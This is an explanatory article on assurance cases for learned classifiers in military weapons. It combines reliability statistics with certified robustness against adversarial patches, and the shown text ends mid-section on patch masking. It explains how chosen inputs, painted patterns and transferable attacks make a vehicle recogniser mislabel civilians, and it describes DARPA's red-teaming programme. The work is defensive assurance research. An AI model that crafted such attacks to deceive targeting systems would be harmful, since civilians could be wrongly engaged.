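# Assurance arguments for military AI that combine statistical acceptance tests with worst-case adversarial evidence

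## What accreditation asks of a learned component in a weapon

An assurance argument is a written case, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Safety engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. For a weapon that relies on artificial intelligence, the argument has to cover both the weather, terrain and traffic the weapon ordinarily meets and scenes that an enemy who has studied the weapon has arranged to make it fail. Testers can assess the weapon in ordinary conditions by running many random trials and counting the failures. Counting helps much less against the enemy, who does not choose at random. One response is to add separate evidence about the worst that an attacker could do within stated limits.

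Defence rules, safety engineering and security certification each supply pieces of this two-part scheme. No published weapon approval appears to set it out in full, so it remains a proposal assembled from existing practice. Most of the vocabulary comes from US defence acquisition, the Pentagon's process for developing and buying equipment.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

In US policy, verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) apply to models, simulations and their associated data, not to the weapon itself. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines the three terms. Verification is the process of determining that a simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation is the process of determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world for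 its intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

A program that renders artificial pictures of vehicles in fog must be verified, validated and accredited. Verification checks that the program computes fog the way the design document describes. Validation compares its pictures with what a camera records in real fog. A program can pass the first check and fail the second if the programmers correctly implemented a poor theory of fog. Accreditation comes last, when a named authority approves the pictures for a particular job, such as estimating how often a camera system misidentifies vehicles in bad weather.

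Under the department's rules, the "specific intended use" is a detailed statement of the problem the user wants to solve, how the user will apply the simulation and what kind of output it gives. The record must also include the version, the acceptance criteria, the known limitations and the person or body that made the decision. Approval for one purpose therefore does not carry over to another. A simulator that is good enough for ordinary fog may be useless for predicting the effect of a pattern that an enemy has painted on a lorry, because the result would depend on ink, gloss and viewing angle, and nobody has checked how the simulator models those against reality. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency also has the final word on the validity of simulated foreign forces.

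People also speak loosely of accrediting a weapon or one of its components, meaning that officials have accepted it for use. This looser sense applies to a learned component. The simulation rules provide no single certificate of accreditation for such a component, but the practices behind them transfer well: a stated use, criteria written down beforehand, and a named person who decides.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

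A weapon on its way to the field goes through contractor, developmental, and operational testing, in that order, and then further testing after the military has accepted it (Department of Defense, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, 2025).

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. Government test teams measure what the system can do, where it breaks and what risks it carries, and their results inform engineering and purchasing decisions. In operational testing, an operational test agency determines whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, with the people who will use it. Live-fire testing examines whether the system withstands enemy action (survivability) and has the intended effect on its target (lethality). The Department of Defense (2024) has a separate manual of procedures for live-fire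 testing. That manual sits under Instruction 5000.98, which the Department of Defense (2024) issued in December 2024 to govern both operational and live-fire testing. *DoW Issuances*, a list published under the department's newer name, the Department of War, still included the instruction in September 2026.

Accreditation in the strict sense applies here to the simulations used in testing. Live trials are expensive, and some conditions are too rare or dangerous to stage, so testers fill the gaps with simulations, which they must verify, validate and accredit under the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024).

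For older weapons, enemy action meant mostly shells, missiles, jamming and, later, hacking. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, also requires live-fire tests to include evasion, the deliberate deception of an AI system.

Weapons with autonomous functions are also subject to the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims in part to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to attacks the operators did not intend. In a passage reproduced in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the directive makes the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for judging whether such weapons have met rigorous standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary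 action". The standards are supposed to provide "sufficient confidence" that the department has minimised failures. The passage does not define sufficient confidence numerically or explain how to combine evidence about enemy action with other evidence. A two-part argument is one way to combine them.

The directive's wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

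### Learned classifiers and adversarial inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as pictures of vehicles into "civilian" and "armoured". In older classifiers, a programmer writes the rules, such as calling an object armoured if it has tracks and a turret. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this procedural AI and treats it as ordinary software for testing purposes. A tester can read the rule, find where the answer changes, try cases on either side and reason about the cases left untested.

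In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples and correct it when it is wrong, and the procedure emerges from the corrections. (The "model" here is the trained classifier, not a set of simulation rules. The guidebook warns readers about the double meaning.) The result is a set of numerical parameters, possibly hundreds of millions of them in a computer-vision system, and most have no plain meaning in terms of tracks or turrets, so there is no rule to read. The model may classify two pictures correctly but misclassify a third that looks to a person halfway between them. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs can be sensitive to small changes in the input, and that testers therefore struggle to generalise from particular results. It recommends complementing physical tests with formal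 methods, which are techniques of mathematical proof.

Testers can estimate how often a component fails without knowing how it works internally, provided that the test sample resembles the conditions of use. The estimate can become unreliable when another party chooses those conditions, because the sample may no longer resemble them.

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives the wrong output. The alteration may be one that a human would overlook or ignore. The National Academies describe a well-known example in which researchers changed the image of a stop sign so slightly that a driver would still have stopped, but the classifier labelled it a speed limit sign.

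A toy calculation shows why random testing misses such cases. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, counting half of them positively and half negatively, and its label flips once the total has moved by 20. Suppose also that every pixel changes by 0.01, either up or down. If a coin toss decides each direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 1, which is 0.01 times the square root of 10,000. If an attacker who knows the signs picks the directions, nothing cancels and the total moves by 100, five times what is needed to flip the label. A tester who tossed coins would not see the label flip in any practical number of trials. Close to a given image, many real networks behave roughly like a simple sum, and that is often enough for the attack to work.

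The National Academies point out that an adversary can alter the environment in front of the sensor, for example with camouflage, and so bypass network defences without breaking into a computer. They add that attacks on the ordinary software and networks around an AI component may be a larger risk than the newer attacks on the component itself.

### The assurance case and its two legs

An assurance case is a structured argument that a claim about a system is true. Its author divides the top claim into smaller claims that evidence can support, and states the assumptions under which the smaller claims together imply the top one. Each line of argument, together with its evidence, is called a leg of the case.

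*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes assurance cases for AI in US defence. Its writers come from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work for it, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but the framework is a proposal and has no force as policy. Its standard top claim is that a system, operating within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook also recommends assurance cases and, separately, adversarial testing, but a programme may decline this advice.

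The argument for a single assurance case is that separate reviews can each pass an unsafe system. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that two groups review. The penetration testers look for familiar software weaknesses and never try a manipulated image. The safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider that an adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed in the camera's view, could send the robot into a dangerous manoeuvre. Both groups approve the robot because each reviews only its own field and the patch falls outside both.

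For a learned component in a weapon, the two-part case looks like this:

- Top claim: in its stated use, the component is acceptably unlikely to cause a given harmful failure.
  - Reliability claim: under natural conditions, the probability of that failure is below a stated figure, at a stated confidence. The evidence is a random sample of trials.
  - Bounded-adversary claim: no attack within a defined set causes the failure, or testers found none with a defined effort. The evidence is mathematical proof, attempted attacks, or both.
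  - Assumption: every condition that the component will meet falls under one of the two claims.

Two more terms define the scope of the claims. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the conditions the system will meet in use, such as the share of desert terrain, the amount of rain and the number of lorries for each tank. The adversary bound is the set of limits on the attacker's means, knowledge, access and effort within which the bounded-adversary claim holds.

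The last line of the tree matters more than its length suggests, because neither body of evidence supports it. Trials drawn from the operational profile cannot show that the profile is right, and a proof about small patches does not extend to large ones. Neither claim covers enemies who tamper with the training data so that the model learns a hidden fault, unless the assurance case includes that threat.

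### An invented munition

A single invented example can carry the argument from here on. No real weapon or test programme lies behind its numbers.

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The invented munition in this example carries a vehicle recogniser, a learned classifier that labels each vehicle in the camera image as civilian or as an armoured target. The error that matters here is labelling a civilian vehicle as an armoured target, because it can lead to a wrongful engagement, an attack on something the operators did not intend to attack. An enemy might well want to provoke a wrongful engagement, since it uses up the munition and means that the side that launched it has killed civilians. The opposite error, passing over a tank, also has consequences, but these figures do not include it.

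For the reliability claim, testers showed the recogniser a civilian vehicle in 3,000 trials, with conditions drawn at random from the operational profile for each trial. It made no such error. This supports an error probability below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, provided that the profile is right and nobody is interfering.

The bounded-adversary claim assumes that an attacker can place a printed patch of any design anywhere in the image, provided it covers at most 2% of the image. In a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, that is a square about 78 pixels on a side. The evidence for the claim is a set of certificates, each of which mathematically guarantees that no such patch can change the recogniser's output on one particular image. The testers used 1,000 images of civilian vehicles that they had held out of training. The recogniser gave the right label and the certificate held for 620 of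 them, which is a certified accuracy of 62%.

On those 620 images, no patch within the bound can make the recogniser classify the civilian vehicle as an armoured target. On the other 380, the method could not rule out a successful patch. Such a patch may not exist, but an enemy with time and a copy of the recogniser could search for one. Each of the 620 guarantees covers only a single image, so an image of the same lorry from another angle, or a few seconds later in the munition's approach, needs its own certificate.

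## Reliability claims from random samples

In 3,000 trials, the hypothetical munition's recogniser never mistook a civilian vehicle for an armoured target. The reliability claim based on these trials is that, for inputs drawn independently from the operational profile, the probability p of a failure is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The 95% means that a recogniser with an error rate of 0.1% or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without a failure.

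The probability p is an average over the profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines it for classifiers as the chance of misclassifying the next input, when that input is a random draw from the profile. If Op(x) is the probability that input x comes next, and I(x) is 1 when the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, then

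p = Σ Op(x) · I(x)

The error rate p weights each scene by how often it occurs, so it depends heavily on errors on common scenes, such as a lorry in light rain, and hardly at all on errors on scenes that almost never occur. Every input in the munition's trials showed a civilian vehicle, so p is the error rate per civilian vehicle. A recogniser that labelled everything civilian would have made no errors in these trials, so the buyer also needs trials with tanks.

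### How many trials the claim needs

A recogniser with failure probability p gets one trial right with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a recogniser that sits exactly at the limit to have no more than a 1 − C chance of slipping through, where C is the confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

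rounded up to a whole trial. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence the result is 299 trials. For 0.1% it is 2,995, which is where the munition's 3,000 comes from, and for 0.01% it is 29,956. At 95% confidence the answer is always close to 3 divided by p, so a limit ten times stricter costs about ten times as many trials.

Software engineers have used this arithmetic for decades. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give the standard example of 4,602 failure-free demands, which support a failure probability below 0.1% at 99% confidence. (The formula above gives 4,603. A Bayesian calculation that starts from a uniform prior needs one trial fewer.)

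They also describe a real case with similar numbers. The computer-based protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler hardware backup deserved more credit than it had been given. Statistical tests after the reactor was licensed supported the weaker figure at high confidence.

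A single test result supports many claims, as Littlewood (2007) points out in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*. The munition's 3,000 clean trials support an error rate below 0.15% at 99% confidence, below 0.077% at 90%, or below 0.023% at 50%. A supplier who quotes the 0.023% figure without its confidence level has said nothing false, but the buyer could easily mistake it for a much stronger result.

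If the recogniser fails during the test, the upper limit is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would have a probability of only 5%. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.10% to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. To claim an upper limit of 0.1%, the testers would need about 4,740 trials with one failure or 6,300 with two.

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures they will allow before they start. Suppose they plan for 3,000 clean trials, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 4,740 and accept the recogniser if there are no more failures. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The testers would still report 95% confidence unless somebody corrected the figure.

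### What a pass means for the developer and the buyer

The same formula gives the chance that a recogniser of known quality passes. The table compares the zero-failure test with a longer one that allows two failures.

| True error rate | Passes with no failures in 3,000 trials | Passes with at most two failures in 6,300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% |

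The zero-failure test gives the developer a high risk of having a good recogniser rejected. A recogniser that errs at half the permitted rate fails nearly four times out of five, and one that errs at a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a recogniser needs a true error rate of about 1 in 28,000. The longer test gives the buyer the same protection at the permitted rate and passes good recognisers much more often, but it needs more than twice as many trials. That may rule it out if each trial means flying an aircraft over a range.

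The buyer's 5% is the share of recognisers at the limit that pass, which can differ greatly from the share of passing recognisers that are at the limit. Suppose 100 suppliers each submit a recogniser, and 90 of these have an error rate of 0.1%, which is the limit, while ten have a rate of 0.01%. On average, four or five of the 90 poor recognisers and about seven of the ten good ones pass, so more than a third of those that pass are poor. A buyer who knows something about how the suppliers work should take that knowledge into account.

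A test without errors does not guarantee error-free performance in war. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) note in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, that under reasonable assumptions, a period of failure-free testing supports only an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. By that estimate, a system that makes no errors in 3,000 trials still has about a 50% chance of making at least one error in the next 3,000 civilian vehicles.

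### Whether the trials are independent

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why failures often come in clusters. The inputs on which a program fails tend to lie close together, in what engineers call a failure region. A system in operation receives a sequence of neighbouring inputs, so once one input falls in a failure region, the next ones tend to fall there too.

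Successive frames from a munition's dive towards a lorry look much alike, so they are not independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 pictures came from 100 flights, 30 frames each, and that the recogniser gets either every frame of a flight right or every frame wrong. The testers then have only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 3%, thirty times the 0.1% they claimed.

Salako and Zhao consider independence a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and both the system and its surroundings reset in between. Littlewood and Strigini recommend restarting the software for each run where practical, or otherwise choosing runs that are far apart in a long sequence. For the munition, the natural trial is a whole encounter with one vehicle, under freshly drawn conditions. The trial counts as a failure if the label is wrong at any moment when the munition could act on it.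 Defining the trial this way also makes the claim more useful, because a commander cares about errors per vehicle much more than errors per frame.

Some doubt about whether the tests are independent will usually remain. Salako and Zhao calculate how little confidence a cautious assessor could justify given that doubt. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes the answer far too optimistic.

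### Where a combat profile comes from

The operational profile is probably the weakest premise in a reliability claim about a weapon. A telephone company can record the calls its exchange handles, but a munition built for a future war has no such record. Littlewood and Strigini list substitutes, including simulations based on engineering knowledge, recorded inputs from a similar system, and a probability for each mode of operation. Testers could take weather data from archives and civilian traffic from road counts or drone footage. They would still have to guess where the fighting will happen and how many civilians will stay on the roads once it starts.

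The test profile has to match how often conditions occur together, as well as how often each occurs. A program that draws terrain and weather independently will generate unrealistic combinations, such as snow in the desert. Even after the war, when the true conditions are known, nobody can definitively measure how accurate the test profile was. Littlewood and Strigini still advise comparing the profile with the true conditions, since a large difference at least gives warning.

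A correctly run test can still give a misleading result if it assumes the wrong profile. Suppose the recogniser errs on 0.005% of civilian vehicles in open country and 0.2% in towns, and the testers expect 5% of encounters to be in towns. The average error rate is then about 0.015%, and the recogniser has a 64% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test. If the fighting shifts so that 60% of encounters are in towns, the average rises to 0.12%, above the limit, even though the recogniser has not changed.

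Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what testers can still claim when the two profiles differ. A cruder rule follows from the definition of p. If no kind of scene is more than r times as common in the field as in the test, the error rate in the field is at most r times the rate under the test profile. This assumes that scenes of the same kind are alike in both. Towns went from 5% of scenes in the test to 60% in the field, so r is 12, and the claimed limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to 1.2%. If the test profile left out a kind of scene that occurs in the field, r has no limit and the rule gives no bound.

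The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test dataset that shares no item with the data the developers used and that the developers never see. The dataset must be operationally representative and draw on existing scenarios, such as defense planning scenarios, which describe wars the department might have to fight. The operational test agency withholds the data and works with a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager appoints to help maintain them.

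Secrecy matters because a developer who sees the test pictures can tune the recogniser to them, deliberately or not, and a clean result is then weak evidence of how it will perform on new pictures. The planning scenarios are less help in setting the operational profile. A scenario can place a brigade in a particular valley in winter, but someone still has to decide how many of the vehicles there are school buses.

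The independent dataset is also not a plain random sample, because the manual requires it to include examples unlike the training data to show how the model performs when conditions change. Testing this is sensible, but it means the failure rate on the whole dataset does not estimate the failure rate in the field. Testers who want both can draw one part at random from the profile, count failures on that part for the reliability claim, and report the unusual examples separately. They could also weight each example by how common it should be, if they know.

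The manual also allows synthetic images in the dataset. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that these are a fair substitute only if they share the correlations the model relies on, and that developers and operators typically don't know beforehand which correlations those are. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which proposes weighting evidence of robustness by the profile, likewise notes that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set represents actual use.

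### Who decides what counts as an error

A person or program, which engineers call the oracle, has to decide whether each label was right. The arithmetic assumes that the oracle never errs. If it misses one error in five at random, the 0.1% limit rises only to 0.125%. The effect is much worse if the oracle and the recogniser make the same mistakes. For example, an analyst who labels vehicles from the same blurred thermal image as the recogniser may mistake the same lorry for a tank, and the error is then recorded as a success.

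In one of Littlewood's models of an assessor's beliefs, more than 17,000 failure-free tests lowered confidence in the system from 99.6% to 66.8%. The results could mean that the program was very good or that the oracle was missing failures, and with those starting beliefs, the second explanation became more likely. Testers on a range can avoid this doubt by parking a known lorry in a known place, so they don't need the footage to identify it, but in combat they would often have only the footage.

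The record should also state which type of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider an assessor who has reached 95% confidence in a classifier and then sees it fail once, and ask what the most sceptical person with the same background evidence could conclude. If the log records the type of error, the sceptic may already have believed that any classifier good enough to accept makes only the other type. The failure then rules out every acceptable classifier, and no number of later successes restores confidence. Confidence does recover after a finite number of successes if the log records only that a failure occurred, so the less detailed log supports a more optimistic conclusion. The result is less drastic if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, but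 the less detailed log can still mislead.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

The reliability claim applies only to the set of parameters that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini report that assessors in some safety-critical fields treat any changed program as a new one and restart the evaluation, because they cannot bound the harm a new fault might do. Retraining is clearly such a change. Compressing a model to fit on the munition's small processor is also one, though less obviously, and the Department of Defense tells testers in its manual to consider the effects of compression and conversion. The Department also requires plans that specify when models are retrained and what will trigger new tests after fielding.

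Drift occurs when the world changes but the model stays the same. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists enemy responses to friendly tactics as one cause of drift. If the enemy starts moving troops in civilian lorries, the mixture of vehicles on the road changes and the old profile is out of date, even if nobody has tried to deceive the recogniser.

### Why the claim does not cover chosen inputs

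Suppose every premise holds, and the recogniser has a failure region covering one millionth of the profile. It might consist of lorries with a particular arrangement of stripes on the roof, seen from a particular height. The chance that 3,000 random trials hit it even once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The testers would need about 3 million trials for a 95% chance of finding it.

Missing this region hardly matters under natural conditions, because it adds only 0.0001% to the error rate, a thousandth of what the buyer has agreed to tolerate, and the reliability claim remains true. But an enemy who discovers the stripes can paint them on every lorry. If the pattern works reliably in the field, the recogniser fails each time, and the scene that was one in a million under the profile is now the only one the munition encounters. In the rule for mismatched profiles, r is then 1 million,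 and multiplying the 0.1% limit by a million gives a bound far above 100%, so the rule no longer limits the error rate.

The enemy also does not have to find a pattern by chance, as the testers did. An attacker with a copy of the recogniser can calculate one, much as in the earlier sum of 10,000 pixels. That pattern may be one that no civilian lorry has ever carried, in which case its share of the profile is zero and no number of random trials would have found it.

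## Bounded-adversary claims and certified robustness

Random trials reveal little about inputs chosen by an attacker, so the second leg of the assurance case does not depend on how likely an attack is. It specifies what the attacker may do and is meant to show that no attack within those limits makes the recogniser fail.

### The parts of the claim

A complete bounded-adversary claim states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted alterations, effort and time. For the munition's patch claim, these are:

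| Part | The munition's patch claim |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the recogniser label a civilian vehicle as an armoured target |
| Knowledge | Everything, including the recogniser's parameters |
| Access | The scene in front of the camera, but not the munition's computer or the training data |
| Permitted alterations | One square patch of any design, anywhere in the image, covering at most 2% of it |
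| Effort | Unlimited |
| Time | Unlimited, for as long as the parameters stay the same |

If a supplier leaves out one of these, the buyer can't tell what the claim covers. "Robust to patches" could mean patches covering 2% of the image or 0.2%, designed by someone who has the model's parameters or by someone guessing. The attacker's goal should be stated just as precisely. All 1,000 of the munition's test images showed civilian vehicles, so the certificates don't cover an enemy's attempts to hide a tank.

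An attacker's knowledge is what they have learned about the model, and their access is what they can interact with. The National Academies found that existing research on attacks assumes unimpeded access to the model, which they thought an enemy was unlikely to have when a fielded Air Force system has ordinary protections. They also warned that attacks transfer, so an enemy can develop a pattern on their own model and use it against one they have never seen. Some munitions fall to the ground without exploding, which gives the enemy a simpler route to the model because the recogniser is still inside. It seems prudent to assume that the enemy has the model's parameters unless somebody can give a good reason to think otherwise.

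### Proof and search

A claim with these parts can take two logical forms. One is that no attack in this set succeeds. For the munition, a patch 78 pixels square has 18,252 colour values, so the number of possible designs has about 44,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, so only a mathematical proof can establish the claim, though a single working patch would refute it.

The other form of claim is "the testers found no attack with this effort". It describes a search, so it stays true even if an attack exists. Its value depends on how the testers' search compares with the enemy's. The formula for random trials does not apply, because 3,000 failed attacks are not 3,000 random draws from whatever the enemy will try. A tester who repeats one weak method 3,000 times learns little more than from the first few attempts. Security certifiers rate attacker effort in points, but a rating only describes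 the search and does not prove that no attack exists.

The proof form is easier to state because, if no patch in the set works, it doesn't matter how much the enemy knows or how long they look. The table can therefore say "everything" and "unlimited". In the search form, the testers have to fill in all six parts from what they did. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, describe a method from Sandia National Laboratories in which the assessment team fixes the threat models and the rules of engagement at the outset. They want the team to be independent of the developers, so that nobody's career suffers from an unwelcome finding. They also expect a much better assessment if the team can see the training data and the developers' design decisions. A search without that access is weaker evidence, even if it takes as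 long.

An annual contest tests neural-network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove properties of trained networks. Each problem gives a verifier a network, a set of permitted inputs, a required output and a time limit. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it, which anybody can check by running the network. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and refines the most promising ones. When it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, an answer its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". It came last of the seven ranked tools. The same answer might be quite useful in a weapon test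 if the report described it as the result of a search.

### SABER, a programme of search

The US military's main current effort to organise such searches is SABER, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the programme aims to build a model "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could be in service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so the results may not carry over to military operations.

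The plan has two series of exercises. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out four experiments in each, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first series a ground vehicle drives itself to a goal and the red team tries to slow it down. The red team's score is

score = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

where P is the vehicle's average speed under attack divided by its speed without attack, T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack halves the speed, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.3. The score is 2.5. If the team learns to produce the same attack in half the time, the score rises to 3.0, a 20% improvement, although the vehicle goes no slower than before. An assurance case would therefore need P, T and C separately.

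Some of the programme's other measurements would be directly usable in a bounded-adversary claim. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes planned experiments with white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access, ranging from full knowledge of the model to almost none. The red team has no fixed limit on computing, but the organisers measure how much it uses. Each event lasts at least seven days. Improving the defences is outside the programme's scope, though the red team will share its findings.

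Bastian's plan requires the score to rise by 20% between the first and third experiments, with a goal of 40% by the fourth. A vehicle that withstands the red team in the first month could fail in the ninth only because the red team has improved, and every claim that rests on search has this weakness.

### Proving bounds on a network's output

A neural network is a chain of simple operations. Each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and, in many vision networks, replaces a negative total with zero. In bound propagation, the verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel in a picture could take and works out, layer by layer, the range that each neuron could produce. If every output in the final range gives the right label, the picture has a certificate.

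A toy network takes one pixel as input. The pixel's brightness is 0.5, and an attacker may shift it to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron doubles the brightness, giving an output between 0.8 and 1.2, and another passes it on unchanged, giving an output between 0.4 and 0.6. The final score is the first output minus the second minus 0.25, and a positive score means "civilian". The lowest possible score therefore appears to be 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the verifier can't issue a certificate.

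However, no attack exists. The first neuron is 0.8 only when the pixel's brightness is 0.4, and then the second neuron is also 0.4. The score equals the brightness minus 0.25, so it never falls below 0.15. The verifier was wrong because it treated the two neurons as if they could vary independently.

One remedy, linear bound propagation, keeps each bound as a straight-line function of the input, which preserves the connection between the neurons. The other, branch-and-bound, splits the problem into pieces. If the verifier cuts the pixel's range at 0.5 and repeats the calculation on each half, the lowest scores are 0.05 and 0.15. Both are positive, so the certificate holds. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest, combines the two methods.

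A verifier is complete if it can keep splitting the problem until it has either proved every piece or found a counterexample. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer, but the time needed can be prohibitive. In larger networks, verifiers usually split on neurons, treating a positive and a negative total input as separate cases. Twenty undecided neurons give about a million combinations. Good verifiers discard most of these early, but an image network may have many thousands of undecided neurons. An incomplete verifier stops sooner, but it may fail to certify an image even when no attack within the bound could change its classification.

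Kaulen and colleagues list the problems set for entrants in 2025. The regular track, whose problems the entrants chose by vote, includes networks with up to 3.8 million parameters that classify small colour images. The extended track includes VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, and a network from the YOLO family of object detectors. Some of these problems may have gone unsolved. Unlike a classifier, a detector returns a list of boxes around objects, so the claim has to specify how far a box may move before the output counts as changed.

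The contest's problem on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, shows the difficulty. The proposers had to cut the number of layers. The resulting networks had about 70,000 parameters and classified only 60% to 62% of pictures correctly before any attack. The pictures were 32 pixels square, and the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The proposers left out cases that a simple method could already prove and those where an attack succeeded, and gave verifiers 100 seconds for each of the rest.

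### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify large networks without analysing their neurons. They build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to every colour value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

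Suppose that f labels noisy copies of a lorry "civilian" with probability pA. An attacker now changes the picture by δ, a list with one change for each colour value. Its size, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The proof establishes how large ‖δ‖ can be before "civilian" might lose its majority:

1. The noise spreads equally in all directions. Along the direction of δ it is therefore an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, centred on the original picture.
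2. The proof uses no fact about f except pA, so it has to assume the worst f that fits. That is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which gives the label "civilian" to everything on the side that the attacker is moving away from.
3. For the civilian side to contain a share pA of the noise, the boundary must lie at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) from the original picture. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normal variable stays below its mean plus 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time.
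4. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by ‖δ‖. "Civilian" keeps more than half of the noise as long as the centre has not reached the boundary.

The label therefore cannot change if ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA)

With σ at 0.5 and pA at 0.99, R is about 1.16. Pixel values in the image run from 0 to 1, and ‖δ‖ combines the changes to all of them, so this radius covers only small changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who spreads a change of size 1.16 evenly over them can alter each by only 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a size of 1.73 and lies outside the radius. Turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white gives a size of 17.3, about fifteen times the radius.

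More computing does not close this gap. Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies, at 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the right label, the radius at σ = 0.5 is at most about 1.9. Covering the small patch would take noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5, several times the range from black to white, which would obliterate the picture.

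Smoothing also slows classification. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Classifying a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but g then gave no answer 12% of the time because no label was far enough ahead. An attacker can cause this with changes smaller than R. A munition diving at 50 metres a second would travel 7.5 metres during each classification if its small processor were as fast as the researchers' hardware.

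### Masking a patch

A patch can change its pixels by any amount but occupies a small area, and masking defences exploit this. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022 that covers parts of the picture in two rounds. The designers first choose a set of blank masks such that, wherever the patch lies, at least one mask hides it completely. The defence then works as follows:

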